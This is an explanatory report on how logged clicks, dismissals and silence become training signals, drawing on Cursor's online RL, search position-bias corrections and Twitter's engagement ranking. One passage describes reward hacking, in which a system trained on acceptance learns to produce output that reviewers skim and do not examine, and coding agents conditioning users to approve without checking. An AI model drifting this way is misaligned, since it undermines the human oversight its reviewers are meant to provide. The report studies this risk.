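# Learning from tired reviewers: how accept, dismiss and ignore signals shape AI systems

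## How a reviewer's click becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn from what people do with their output. A doctor dismisses a warning about a drug, a programmer presses a key to accept a suggested line of code, a reader scrolls past a post, and software logs each response. Developers train on these logs because they are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone whose logged response is used in training, whether analyst, clinician, programmer, paid rater or ordinary user, though many of them would not think of themselves as reviewers.

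Each of these systems is designed to track a target, such as whether an alert points to a real attack or whether a piece of code is correct. Checking the target directly takes time and often an expert, so designers use the reviewer's logged response instead. This works when reviewers look at the output and respond to what they find. Tired or hurried reviewers may click out of habit without looking, and a system trained on those clicks can learn to fit the habit.

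### From a click to a number

A learning algorithm can't use a log entry until someone decides what it counts as. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this step as a translation. Software takes a measurement, such as a button press, attaches it to the behaviour it concerns, and converts it into a value. The translation is trivial for a slider rating, which is already a value, but a frown or a muttered complaint requires a statistical model to estimate the value.

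A reviewer's click usually becomes a label or a reward. A label is a tag on an example, such as "accepted" or "not accepted", and a model can learn to predict the tag from the output. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in public use whose developers trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would lead the user to continue the conversation or press thumbs-up. They used those predictions to choose which replies to train on.

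A reward is a number that training pushes the system to increase. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain that the code-editor company Cursor published in September 2025, explains the arithmetic for a system that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the developers want it to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25 and is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. During training, the system varies its suggestions, and the algorithm makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size, among other things. The reward in the example has no term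 for whether the code works, so correctness affects it only so far as programmers notice it before they accept or reject the suggestion.

This kind of training needs responses to the current version of the system, because responses to an older version are about suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore sends a new version to its users, gathers their responses, and trains again. Jackson and colleagues say each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. This is a feedback loop, because the system's output changes the behaviour or data on which it next trains. Any mistake in interpreting the responses also affects later rounds of training.

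Accepting, dismissing and ignoring are all implicit feedback, which means that developers infer a judgement from behaviour instead of asking for it. Even a deliberate click on "dismiss" is implicit, because the doctor who makes it has not been asked whether the warning was right. The warning may have been right, and the doctor may have already dealt with the problem. Writers use the term in different ways. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, apply it to facial expressions and gestures, and note that others apply it to what a person conveys by giving no feedback at all.

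Implicit feedback takes no extra work from the reviewer, but its meaning is less clear. Cui and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their own pay. The researchers then watched the films beside a replay of the taxi's moves, with the identity of the objects hidden, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by how much each earned or lost. Five of the six researchers did better than random ranking on average, but only one did so by a statistically reliable margin. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, points out that explicit feedback contains both likes and dislikes, whereas designers have typically treated implicit feedback as a sign of liking only. The same study adds that some users now click and linger on purpose to steer their feeds, so behaviour that looks unguarded may be deliberate.

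### What silence can mean

A click shows that the reviewer acted, but a missing click is a judgement against the output only if the reviewer saw the item and did not want it. The reviewer may instead have never seen it, or may have seen it, and perhaps even liked it, but been too busy to act.

Research on search and recommendation has dealt mostly with unseen items. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, says the characteristic problem of click data is that a missing click does not reveal whether the user examined the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, write the chance of a click as the chance that the user was exposed to the item multiplied by the chance that the item is relevant to that user, neither of which is visible in the log.

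*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes chat users who, like busy reviewers, may approve of an answer without acting on it. The action in this case is copying text from the answer. The paper classifies responses by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed directly. Users copy text only when both are true, so the other three combinations look the same in the data. A 20% copy rate could mean that a fifth of users liked the answer and all of those who liked it copied it, or that all users liked it and a fifth copied it.

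Programmers have written incompatible rules for turning a reviewer's lack of response into data. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a reconstruction of Cursor's method with open-source tools, the editor reports a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. This rule gives the same label to a suggestion the programmer is still reading after ten seconds and one left on the screen while the programmer is away. RLinf's published trial used another language model's scores in place of real users, so it does not measure the harm this causes. Microsoft's programming interface for the editor VS Code keeps more information. It records a suggestion as accepted or rejected only after an explicit action, and otherwise as ignored, along with whether the user went on to type something different. Metz and colleagues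 mention another interpretation, in which a person who could have objected and did not has silently agreed.

A reviewer's silence can sometimes be a reliable signal. *Bsmooth* (2016) studied a system that learns which sense of an ambiguous search term people intend, and compared workers' explicit choices with cases where they let the default stand. Its estimate of the effect of laziness averaged about 5% over 62 terms, though with a wide spread (plus or minus 13%). The estimate stayed about as small when the researchers changed the default. They could measure this effect because they had explicit answers for comparison.

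Another option is to learn nothing from unclear responses. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's attempts at simulated shopping tasks, using a separate model to interpret the simulated customers' reactions. One version of that separate model counted polite remarks as approval even when the customer had given up, and three of five simulated deployments collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and discarded the reaction if not. With this version, four of five deployments stayed close to the level achieved by training on true outcomes for two weeks. Their performance then declined, because discarding ambiguous reactions left clean training examples but too few of them.

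### A model of acceptance

A small amount of algebra shows when careless reviewing does lasting damage and when it merely slows things down. Let e be the examination probability, the chance that a reviewer looks at an output closely enough to judge it. Let q be the chance that the output is correct, and assume that careful review accepts exactly the correct outputs. A reviewer who does not look falls back on a default action, such as approving a request or closing an alert. Let d be the chance that a reviewer accepts without looking. Then:

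P(accept) = e·q + (1 − e)·d

The term e·q covers acceptances that follow a real look, and (1 − e)·d covers the rest.

The formula is a special case of a result in Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, who studied labels that flip with a probability depending on the item and on its true label. In the present case a correct output suffers a wrong rejection with probability (1 − e)(1 − d), and an incorrect one slips through with probability (1 − e)d. Menon and colleagues require the two probabilities to sum to less than one, since otherwise the labels carry no information about the truth. Here they sum to 1 − e, so the requirement is that e be above zero. Somebody has to look, at least some of the time. Oosterhuis uses an equation of the same shape for search, in which the chance of a click is a multiple of relevance plus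 a constant, with both numbers depending on the item's position on the page. (The constant has a different origin there: people examine a highly placed result and click it against their own preference, because they trust the ranking.)

Suppose first that e and d are the same for every output. The acceptance rate then rises linearly with q, with slope e, so outputs that are correct more often are accepted more often. Inattention shrinks the differences between outputs but doesn't change their order. Take two outputs that are correct 80% and 60% of the time, with e = 0.3 and d = 0.95. Reviewers accept them 90.5% and 84.5% of the time, so the gap shrinks from twenty points to six. A developer can compensate by collecting more data. Detecting the six-point gap at two standard errors takes about 240 reviews of each output, compared with about 40 if reviewers examined everything.

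In the next example, reviewers' attention differs between the outputs, while d stays at 0.95. Output A is correct 80% of the time, and reviewers usually examine it. Output B is correct 60% of the time, but it is easy to skim and reviewers mostly let it through.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct (q) | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of examination (e) | 90% | 30% |
| Accepted after examination | 72% | 18% |
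| Accepted without examination | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| Accepted in all | 81.5% | 84.5% |

Under Cursor's illustrative weights, A would earn 0.565 on average and B, the worse output, would earn 0.595, so training would move the system towards B. More data would not correct this. After about 1,250 reviews of each output, B's lead would be two standard errors above zero, and further reviews would make the wrong ranking look more certain. These numbers are invented to show what can happen, and we would need evidence to know how often it does.

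Rearranging the formula as d + e(q − d) shows that acceptance changes with examination in proportion to q − d, which explains the reversal. Where people approve by default, d is above q for nearly every output, so examination almost always lowers acceptance, and the training signal favors output that reviewers don't examine. In the example, B overtakes A once reviewers examine B less than about 39% of the time. In an alert queue, the default is to close the alert, so d is near zero and examination raises acceptance, which favors output that catches the eye. With d = 0.05, an alert that is correct 80% of the time but examined 10% of the time gets accepted 12.5% of the time, while one that is correct 40% of the time and examined 60% of the time gets accepted 26% of the time. The ranking can also reverse if the default varies between outputs because some look routine and others look odd.

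Labels can still be useful when reviewers' attention is uneven. Menon and colleagues prove that if the chance of a flipped label depends on the item but not on its true label, and stays below one half, the right yes-or-no decision for each item can still be learned from the labels, given enough data. In the acceptance model, this corresponds to a reviewer who accepts half of outputs at random when not looking (d = 0.5). An output's chance of being accepted then exceeds 50% exactly when its chance of being correct does, however attention varies, but two outputs can still be ranked in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking stays correct when errors are concentrated on the cases that are hardest to call. In one test, they flipped about 30% of the labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly the ones easiest to confuse, and an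 ordinary regression model trained on the result still classified 94% of clean test images correctly. Tired reviewers' errors are worrying to the extent that they aren't concentrated on hard cases.

Even careful reviewers may not accept exactly the correct outputs. Kongsilp also ran customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to update. The software interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Closer attention would not have helped these customers, because they couldn't see the database. Feedback can be wrong because reviewers don't look or because they can't see the information they need, and fatigue is relevant only to the first case.

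### Noise, uneven attention and output that escapes examination

Three effects are easy to run together, and they call for different evidence.

Random noise is the harmless kind of error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes three types of noise distinguished in the literature on faulty labels. The first flips every label with the same probability, the second depends only on the true class, and the third varies with the individual item. Constant e and d produce class-dependent noise. Fatigue can also produce only harmless noise. If analysts pay less attention after lunch, but every type of alert is equally likely to arrive then, each type gets the same average attention and the ranking holds. To show that errors are noise of this kind, a developer needs an audit sample, which is a random selection of cases checked by a person, including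 cases the system would have handled alone. If they are, attention should be about the same for every type of output, and the system's accuracy against the checked answers should keep rising as the data grow.

Bias from uneven attention arises when reviewers systematically give some outputs less attention than others, as might happen if low-priority alerts always come at the end of the shift. Saito and colleagues observe that popular or frequently recommended items draw more clicks even from users with little interest in them. Wang and colleagues observe that people copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy from open-ended chat, even when they are pleased with it. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that holds the output fixed and varies something thought to affect attention, such as the order of a list. Because the output is the same, its correctness cannot explain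 a change in acceptance.

An audit sample gives another way to estimate e, the probability that a reviewer looks at an output. In the acceptance model, reviewers accept correct outputs at the rate e + (1 − e)d and incorrect ones at the rate (1 − e)d, so the difference is e. For output B the rates are 96.5% and 66.5%, which recovers the 30%. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to look at correct and incorrect instances of the same output. Where checked answers are too expensive, statistical methods that estimate each reviewer's reliability may partly replace them.

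The most troubling effect is that the system can learn to produce output people do not examine. Reviewers may pay uneven attention before any training, but training then leads the system to produce more outputs like B because they receive more reward. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the target. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because an algorithm that optimizes for reward will favor skimmable outputs if they receive even slightly more of it. Coding agents that ask permission before they act might also create a loop in which easy approvals lead people to check less.

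The claim that training on clicks makes a system's output easier to skim needs strong evidence. Acceptance should rise from one version to the next while audited correctness stays level or falls, and reviewers should examine outputs less. But reviewers may have grown more tired or more trusting over the same weeks for other reasons, so the same people need to review old and new outputs in random order. New versions also differ in many ways, so the best comparison is with a system trained the same way but on checked answers instead of clicks. If both systems' outputs become easier to skim, the clicks are not the cause.

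### Why a high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts among people who receive many of them, especially repeated or false ones. A high dismissal rate doesn't establish alert fatigue, although people often cite it as evidence. Suppose analysts close 90% of a queue as harmless. They may have examined every alert and correctly found that one in ten was real, in which case they need a better detector. Or half the alerts may be real, and the analysts may have examined about 11% of all alerts and closed 95% of the rest unread, missing most of the attacks. The dismissal rate can't distinguish these cases because it depends on three unknowns: the share of alerts that are real, the share analysts examine, and the share of unexamined alerts they close.

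A rate that climbs during a shift would not be enough either. Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, have argued about a similar inference for years. They distinguish sensitivity, how well a person tells signals from non-signals, from the decision criterion, how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) stresses that a falling detection rate can come from a change in either. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers attribute much of the usual decline to a more cautious criterion, which they trace to motivation and effort, and comparatively little to lost sensitivity.

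Another review, *The vigilance decrement*, describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that shows how growing caution can be mistaken for failing perception. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. When the other words are all ordinary objects, people make almost no false alarms for caution to reduce, so growing caution shows up only as missed targets and looks like failing perception. For one group, the experimenters mixed in names of creatures without four legs, which tempt people into false alarms. Across all responses, both sensitivity and willingness to respond seemed to decline. When the experimenters looked only at the targets and the tempting near-misses, participants still became more cautious, but their sensitivity no longer appeared to decline.

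Logged reviews allow the same separation if somebody has checked which outputs were correct. If reviewers only become more likely to dismiss outputs they haven't examined, their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs fall by the same amount. If they examine fewer outputs, the gap between the two rates narrows. A narrower gap doesn't establish that reviewers are tired, because reviewers who aren't tired may also decide to stop looking after many false alarms. Comparing the same reviewers early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days, helps distinguish the two explanations. Comparing them before and after a rest also helps, because rest should restore a tired reviewer's attention but do little for someone who has decided the alerts aren't worth reading.

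## Search results: treating what nobody looked at as rejected

People mostly look at the top search results. If a developer treats every unclicked result as rejected, the lower ones get counted as rejected by people who never saw them. Researchers have worked on this problem for about twenty years, and their main correction is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to clicks on results that people seldom look at.

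### Where people look

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. When students clicked the top result, they had already looked at the second result in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the fifth in 9%. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where students had to scroll.

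The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google's first result may have been better, so the researchers secretly changed the results for a second group of students. Some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole list reversed. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. When students with swapped lists clicked on just one of the top two results, 15 of 16 clicks went to the first if the judges had rated it higher, and 10 of 17 still went to the first if they had rated the second higher. These figures are rough because the second group had only 22 students, split between three versions of the list. But they suggest that position affects clicks in two ways. People are less likely to see a result low on the list (position bias), and they are more willing to click on a high one because they trust the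 search engine (trust bias).

### How raw clicks preserve an old ranking

Leaving trust aside for now, the simplest model of a click is the product that Saito and colleagues used:

P(click) = P(examined) · P(relevant)

where "relevant" means that a user who looked at the result would want it. This is the acceptance model with d set to zero, because nobody clicks on a result without looking. Researchers call it the position-based model when the chance of examination depends only on the result's place in the list.

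Suppose result A has a relevance of 0.5 but sits low on the page, where 20% of users examine it. Result B has a relevance of 0.3 and sits near the top, where 90% examine it. A gets clicks 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time, and B gets them 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time. A ranker trained to put the most-clicked results first will keep B on top, where 90% of users will still examine it, so B will get more clicks in the next round too. Even a result that every user wanted would get clicks only 20% of the time in A's position, so it could not overtake B.

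The error also spreads to other searches because a ranker learns from a page's features, such as the words it shares with the query. The features the old ranker favoured will be common among pages with many clicks.

One way around this is to use clicks only for comparisons. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the user probably saw both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that such comparisons agreed with their judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that these comparisons can only contradict the order on the page, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the list. Comparing a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it can only confirm that order. In the eye-tracking data, a user who blindly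 clicked on the first link every time would have made that rule look 62% accurate.

### Dividing by the chance of examination

Inverse propensity weighting keeps all the clicks and divides each by the estimated chance that the user examined the result, called the propensity. Suppose θ is the chance of examination at a given position, r is the result's relevance, and C is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The average of C is θ·r, so the average of C/θ is θ·r/θ = r.

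In a thousand showings, A gets 100 clicks, each weighted 1/0.2 = 5, for a total of 500. B gets 270 clicks, each weighted 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, for a total of 300. Per showing, that is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, their true relevances, so A now ranks first. A missing click counts as zero whether or not the user saw the result, so nobody has to work out which missing clicks were rejections.

In 2016 Joachims and colleagues built these weights into training. Their method penalises a new ranker according to how far down it puts each clicked result, and multiplies the penalty by 1/θ. They proved that with enough data this finds the same ranker as training on the true relevances, provided the model of clicks is right and every relevant result has some chance of being seen. Some careless clicking doesn't change which ranker comes out best either, as long as users who examine an irrelevant result click on it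 by mistake equally often at every position.

The weights depend on θ, which has to be estimated because the log doesn't record who looked at what. The most direct way to estimate it is to move results around. A search engine can take the result it would have put first and show it fifth to a few users. Its relevance hasn't changed, so if its click rate falls from 27% to 6%, the fifth position gets about 22% as much attention as the first. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Shuffling the whole list at random would also work, but it gives some users much worse results. Intervention harvesting avoids a new experiment by using old logs in which the same result appeared at different positions for the same query, for instance because the company was testing two rankers.

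If results never change position, it may be impossible to separate relevance from attention. If a result always appears fifth and gets clicks 10% of the time, its relevance could be 0.5 with 20% of users looking, or 0.2 with 50% looking. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses the two-tower model, a design common in industry that uses one neural network to estimate relevance and another to estimate attention. It proves that the model can separate relevance from attention if enough results change places to link all the positions together. The model can also do so approximately if results with similar features appear at different positions.

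### The price of small probabilities

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. The variance of C/θ is r/θ − r². For a result with a relevance of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 if everyone examines the result and 2.25 if 20% do, so a developer needs nine times as many showings for the same precision. If only 1% examine it, each click counts as 100 and the developer needs about 200 times as many showings. Weighting can't help with a result that nobody examines, because it gets no clicks.

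The usual remedy is clipping, which treats any chance of examination below a threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a click on the result that 1% of users examine counts as 10 clicks instead of 100. This makes the estimate steadier, but the result now looks a tenth as relevant as it is.

Joachims and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating clicks on search results that experts had already rated. The chance that a simulated user examined a result fell to 10% at the tenth position, and about a third of clicks landed on irrelevant results. When there were few clicks, training on raw clicks worked better than the weighted method, though clipping helped the latter. As clicks accumulated, the weighted method approached the performance of a ranker trained on the experts' ratings, while the raw-click method barely improved. Underestimating how much attention low positions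 receive could do a lot of damage, while overestimating it did little.

They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. To estimate how much attention each position gets, they spent seven days swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They trained the weighted ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results of both into one list and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-built ranker on 87 queries and lost on 48. It beat a ranker trained on raw clicks on 95 queries and lost on 60. Both comparisons had many ties. This is good evidence that the correction helped on a real system, although the training used only about 7,200 clicks and success was also measured by clicks.

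### When people click because a result is on top

Trust bias makes the division give the wrong answer. Suppose that users who examine B's position always click on a relevant result, but also click on an irrelevant one half the time because the search engine put it there. B, with a relevance of 0.3, now gets clicks 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 58.5% of the time. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.65, which puts B ahead of A again. A larger divisor wouldn't solve the problem in general, because a completely irrelevant result in B's position would get clicks 45% of the time, and dividing 45% by a larger number still wouldn't give zero.

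In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved that no choice of weights can remove trust bias, except in special cases they consider too rare to matter. With trust included, the chance of a click is α·r + β, the equation Oosterhuis later used, where β is the rate of clicks on irrelevant results at that position. Weighting can undo the multiplication by α but not the addition of β, so their correction subtracts β from each response before dividing by α. In the example, α and β both equal 0.45, so the correction gives (0.585 − 0.45)/0.45 = 0.3, which is B's relevance.

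In simulations, this correction beat ordinary weighting in every setting once there were more than a million clicks, but did no better or slightly worse with few clicks. It stayed close to its best performance when α and β had to be estimated from the same clicks. The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so these results show that the mathematics works, but not whether real users behave that way.

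### The Baidu tests

For years most evidence for these corrections came from simulations of this kind. In 2022 Zou and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. None of the four corrections they tried did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reasons to doubt that first comparison. A random ordering of the rated pages scored higher than any trained ranker, and the original team had copied its estimates of attention from a software library instead of measuring the attention of Baidu's users. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, trained better models and estimated attention in four ways. All four estimates showed that the data had a strong position bias to correct.

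The table gives their findings for models that score each search result separately, using features from a language model they trained themselves. The expert score (DCG@10) adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, giving more weight to higher positions.

| Training method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Expert score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
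| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Alternating estimates of attention and relevance | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |

Every correction improved click prediction, but this did not reliably mean better rankings. The two small gains in expert score were within the range of chance, but the loss from inverse propensity weighting was outside it. Methods that compare whole lists of results gained from correction, but by less than 0.1. Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. A method that compares results in pairs scored 8.23 on raw clicks. When the researchers used clicks to train language models from scratch, the best model had no correction, and weighting lowered its score from 8.48 to 7.45.

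All these rankers scored lower than BM25, a formula from the 1990s that rates a page by the query words it contains and doesn't use clicks. BM25 scored 9.54, against 6.69 for a random order. Even the rankers without the correction for position did this badly, so that correction can't be the only problem.

Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations. The rankers learned from pages that had reached the top ten, while the experts rated pages from the top thousand, many of them presumably much worse. Only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranker was also strong, which left less to learn from its clicks. And the experts may not have wanted the same things as the users, who had their own reasons for searching. If so, the expert scores partly measure the wrong thing. The tests don't identify the correct explanation, but they show that better click prediction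 doesn't prove better results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers noticed that two-tower models got worse when their training clicks came from a better search engine. A good engine puts relevant results on top, so relevance and position are correlated and hard to separate. Hager and colleagues showed in 2025 that this correlation causes no bias if the model describes users correctly and results move between positions enough. If the model is wrong, and its errors are larger at some positions than others, a good engine can amplify them. They proposed reweighting the data to compensate and tested the idea in simulations.

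Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, using a log from Sogou, another Chinese search engine. Judged by human ratings of the top ten results, raw clicks scored 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard correction for position scored 0.866. Methods designed to separate position from relevance sometimes did somewhat better. One raised the score for the first result from 0.699 to 0.725 but left the top-ten score unchanged.

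Yu and colleagues also trained rankers on relevance labels from a language model, which don't depend on which results users looked at. On Baidu data, these rankers scored 0.631, against 0.606 for the best click-trained method. The advantage came from less common queries. On the most frequent queries, the click-trained ranker was slightly ahead, at 0.627 against 0.620. They suggest that clicks carry information about a page's quality and authority that a language model misses. The rankers trained on the language model's labels probably benefited because the model followed the same rating guidelines as the people whose ratings were used for the test.

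In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) note that estimates of attention are themselves uncertain, because many combinations of attention and relevance can explain the same clicks about equally well. Existing methods usually report only one combination, whereas the paper's model gives a range of plausible values for each position and each result. On simulated clicks, its ranges centred on the true values, while the ordinary model underestimated attention at the top three positions. A developer could use such ranges to see where the log contains too little information to support a correction, though nobody has yet shown that they help on real clicks.

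### What the correction assumes

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that attention depends on things the developer knows, usually just the position. The eye-tracking study gave reason to doubt this. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, the students looked at more of them, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.7 to 4.0. So the attention the fifth result gets depends partly on how good the first four are.

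Tiredness would cause a similar problem. Suppose fresh users examine a position 40% of the time and tired users 10%, and the log contains equal numbers of both. A swap experiment would estimate the average examination rate at 25%. If a result with a relevance of 0.5 appeared mostly in tired users' searches, it would get clicks about 5% of the time, and dividing that by 25% would give an estimated relevance of 0.2. A developer who knew which users were tired could estimate attention separately for each group. None of these studies measured tiredness, and position bias doesn't depend on it, since students answering ten questions showed the same pattern.

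The correction also assumes that people who examine a result judge it honestly, or at least make mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Trust bias violates this assumption, but subtracting β can correct for it because the bias depends on position. Other errors of judgement affect a result wherever it appears. If people click impulsively on a misleading headline, moving it down the page and weighting its clicks will give a good estimate of how many people would click on it, which may be far more than would find the page useful.

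## Social feeds: clicks against what users say they want

On a social feed, people may see a post clearly but react to it before considering whether they want more like it. A platform that trains on those reactions can learn which posts are hard to resist, and these may not be the posts its users value.

### Quick and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips or may hope the host will take the bowl away, but a host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it.

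Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. One reacts on impulse to the item on the screen, while the other weighs the item's value against what else the user could do with the time. In the model, only the second decision-maker's satisfaction counts as the user's real interest.

Suppose the user is watching short videos. Each is worth v to the considered side while it still wants videos, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth w. After each video, there is a chance q that the considered side wants another. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but each video has a chance p of being tempting enough that the user goes on to the next without thinking. The extra videos are worth nothing and still cost w each. On average:

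session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w·p/(1 − p)

The table uses v = 1.5 and w = 1, so each wanted video brings a net gain of 0.5 and each unwanted one a loss of 1.

| Content | Videos wanted | Extra videos watched on impulse | Session length | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
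| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.7) | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user is twice as satisfied in the second. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart and would rank the fourth row above both. If p rose to 0.75, satisfaction would be negative, so the user's considered side would decide not to visit. The platform would see engagement (clicks, viewing time and other activity) climb steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This happens even if the platform's only goal is to make users happy.

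Tempting content isn't always bad in the model. If the more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, engagement and satisfaction rise together up to a point, after which only engagement keeps rising. Finding out how often real feeds pass that point requires data.

### The Twitter audit

The most detailed evidence comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter then ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

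A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, covering the screen while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They reported the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about partisanship and their feelings towards each political side.

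The table gives the difference between Twitter's feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Twitter's feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
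| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anger felt, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Sadness felt | +0.09 |
| Anxiety felt | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

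The researchers had predicted, in hypotheses registered in advance, that Twitter's feed would make people happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feeds bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, in place of the readers, judged the content of the tweets.

The last two rows are the most relevant to clicks as a training signal. Participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose overall, so engagement wasn't always a misleading signal. But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. The audit didn't record clicks, so it can't show that the same person engaged with a tweet and then said they didn't want it. It also covers one moment on one platform, with a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

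A later study found a similar mismatch using a different measure. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey of the personal values of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). The algorithmic feed was more likely to show posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

### What ranking by stated preference does

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's feed, this one was less partisan and less hostile, contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and made readers feel happier.

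Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side as before. It did not produce a statistically significant improvement over Twitter's feed in how people felt about the two sides. So asking people what they want may give them a calmer feed with less disagreement in it.

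There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. People might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side, which suggests that a platform could combine users' answers with another goal.

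### Adding surveys to the reward

Platforms had begun to distrust clicks years before the audit. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes a viewer looking for tennis highlights who clicks on one promising title after another and finds only fans talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube began to use viewing time as well, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the rating any viewer would give, and checks it against answers held back from training.

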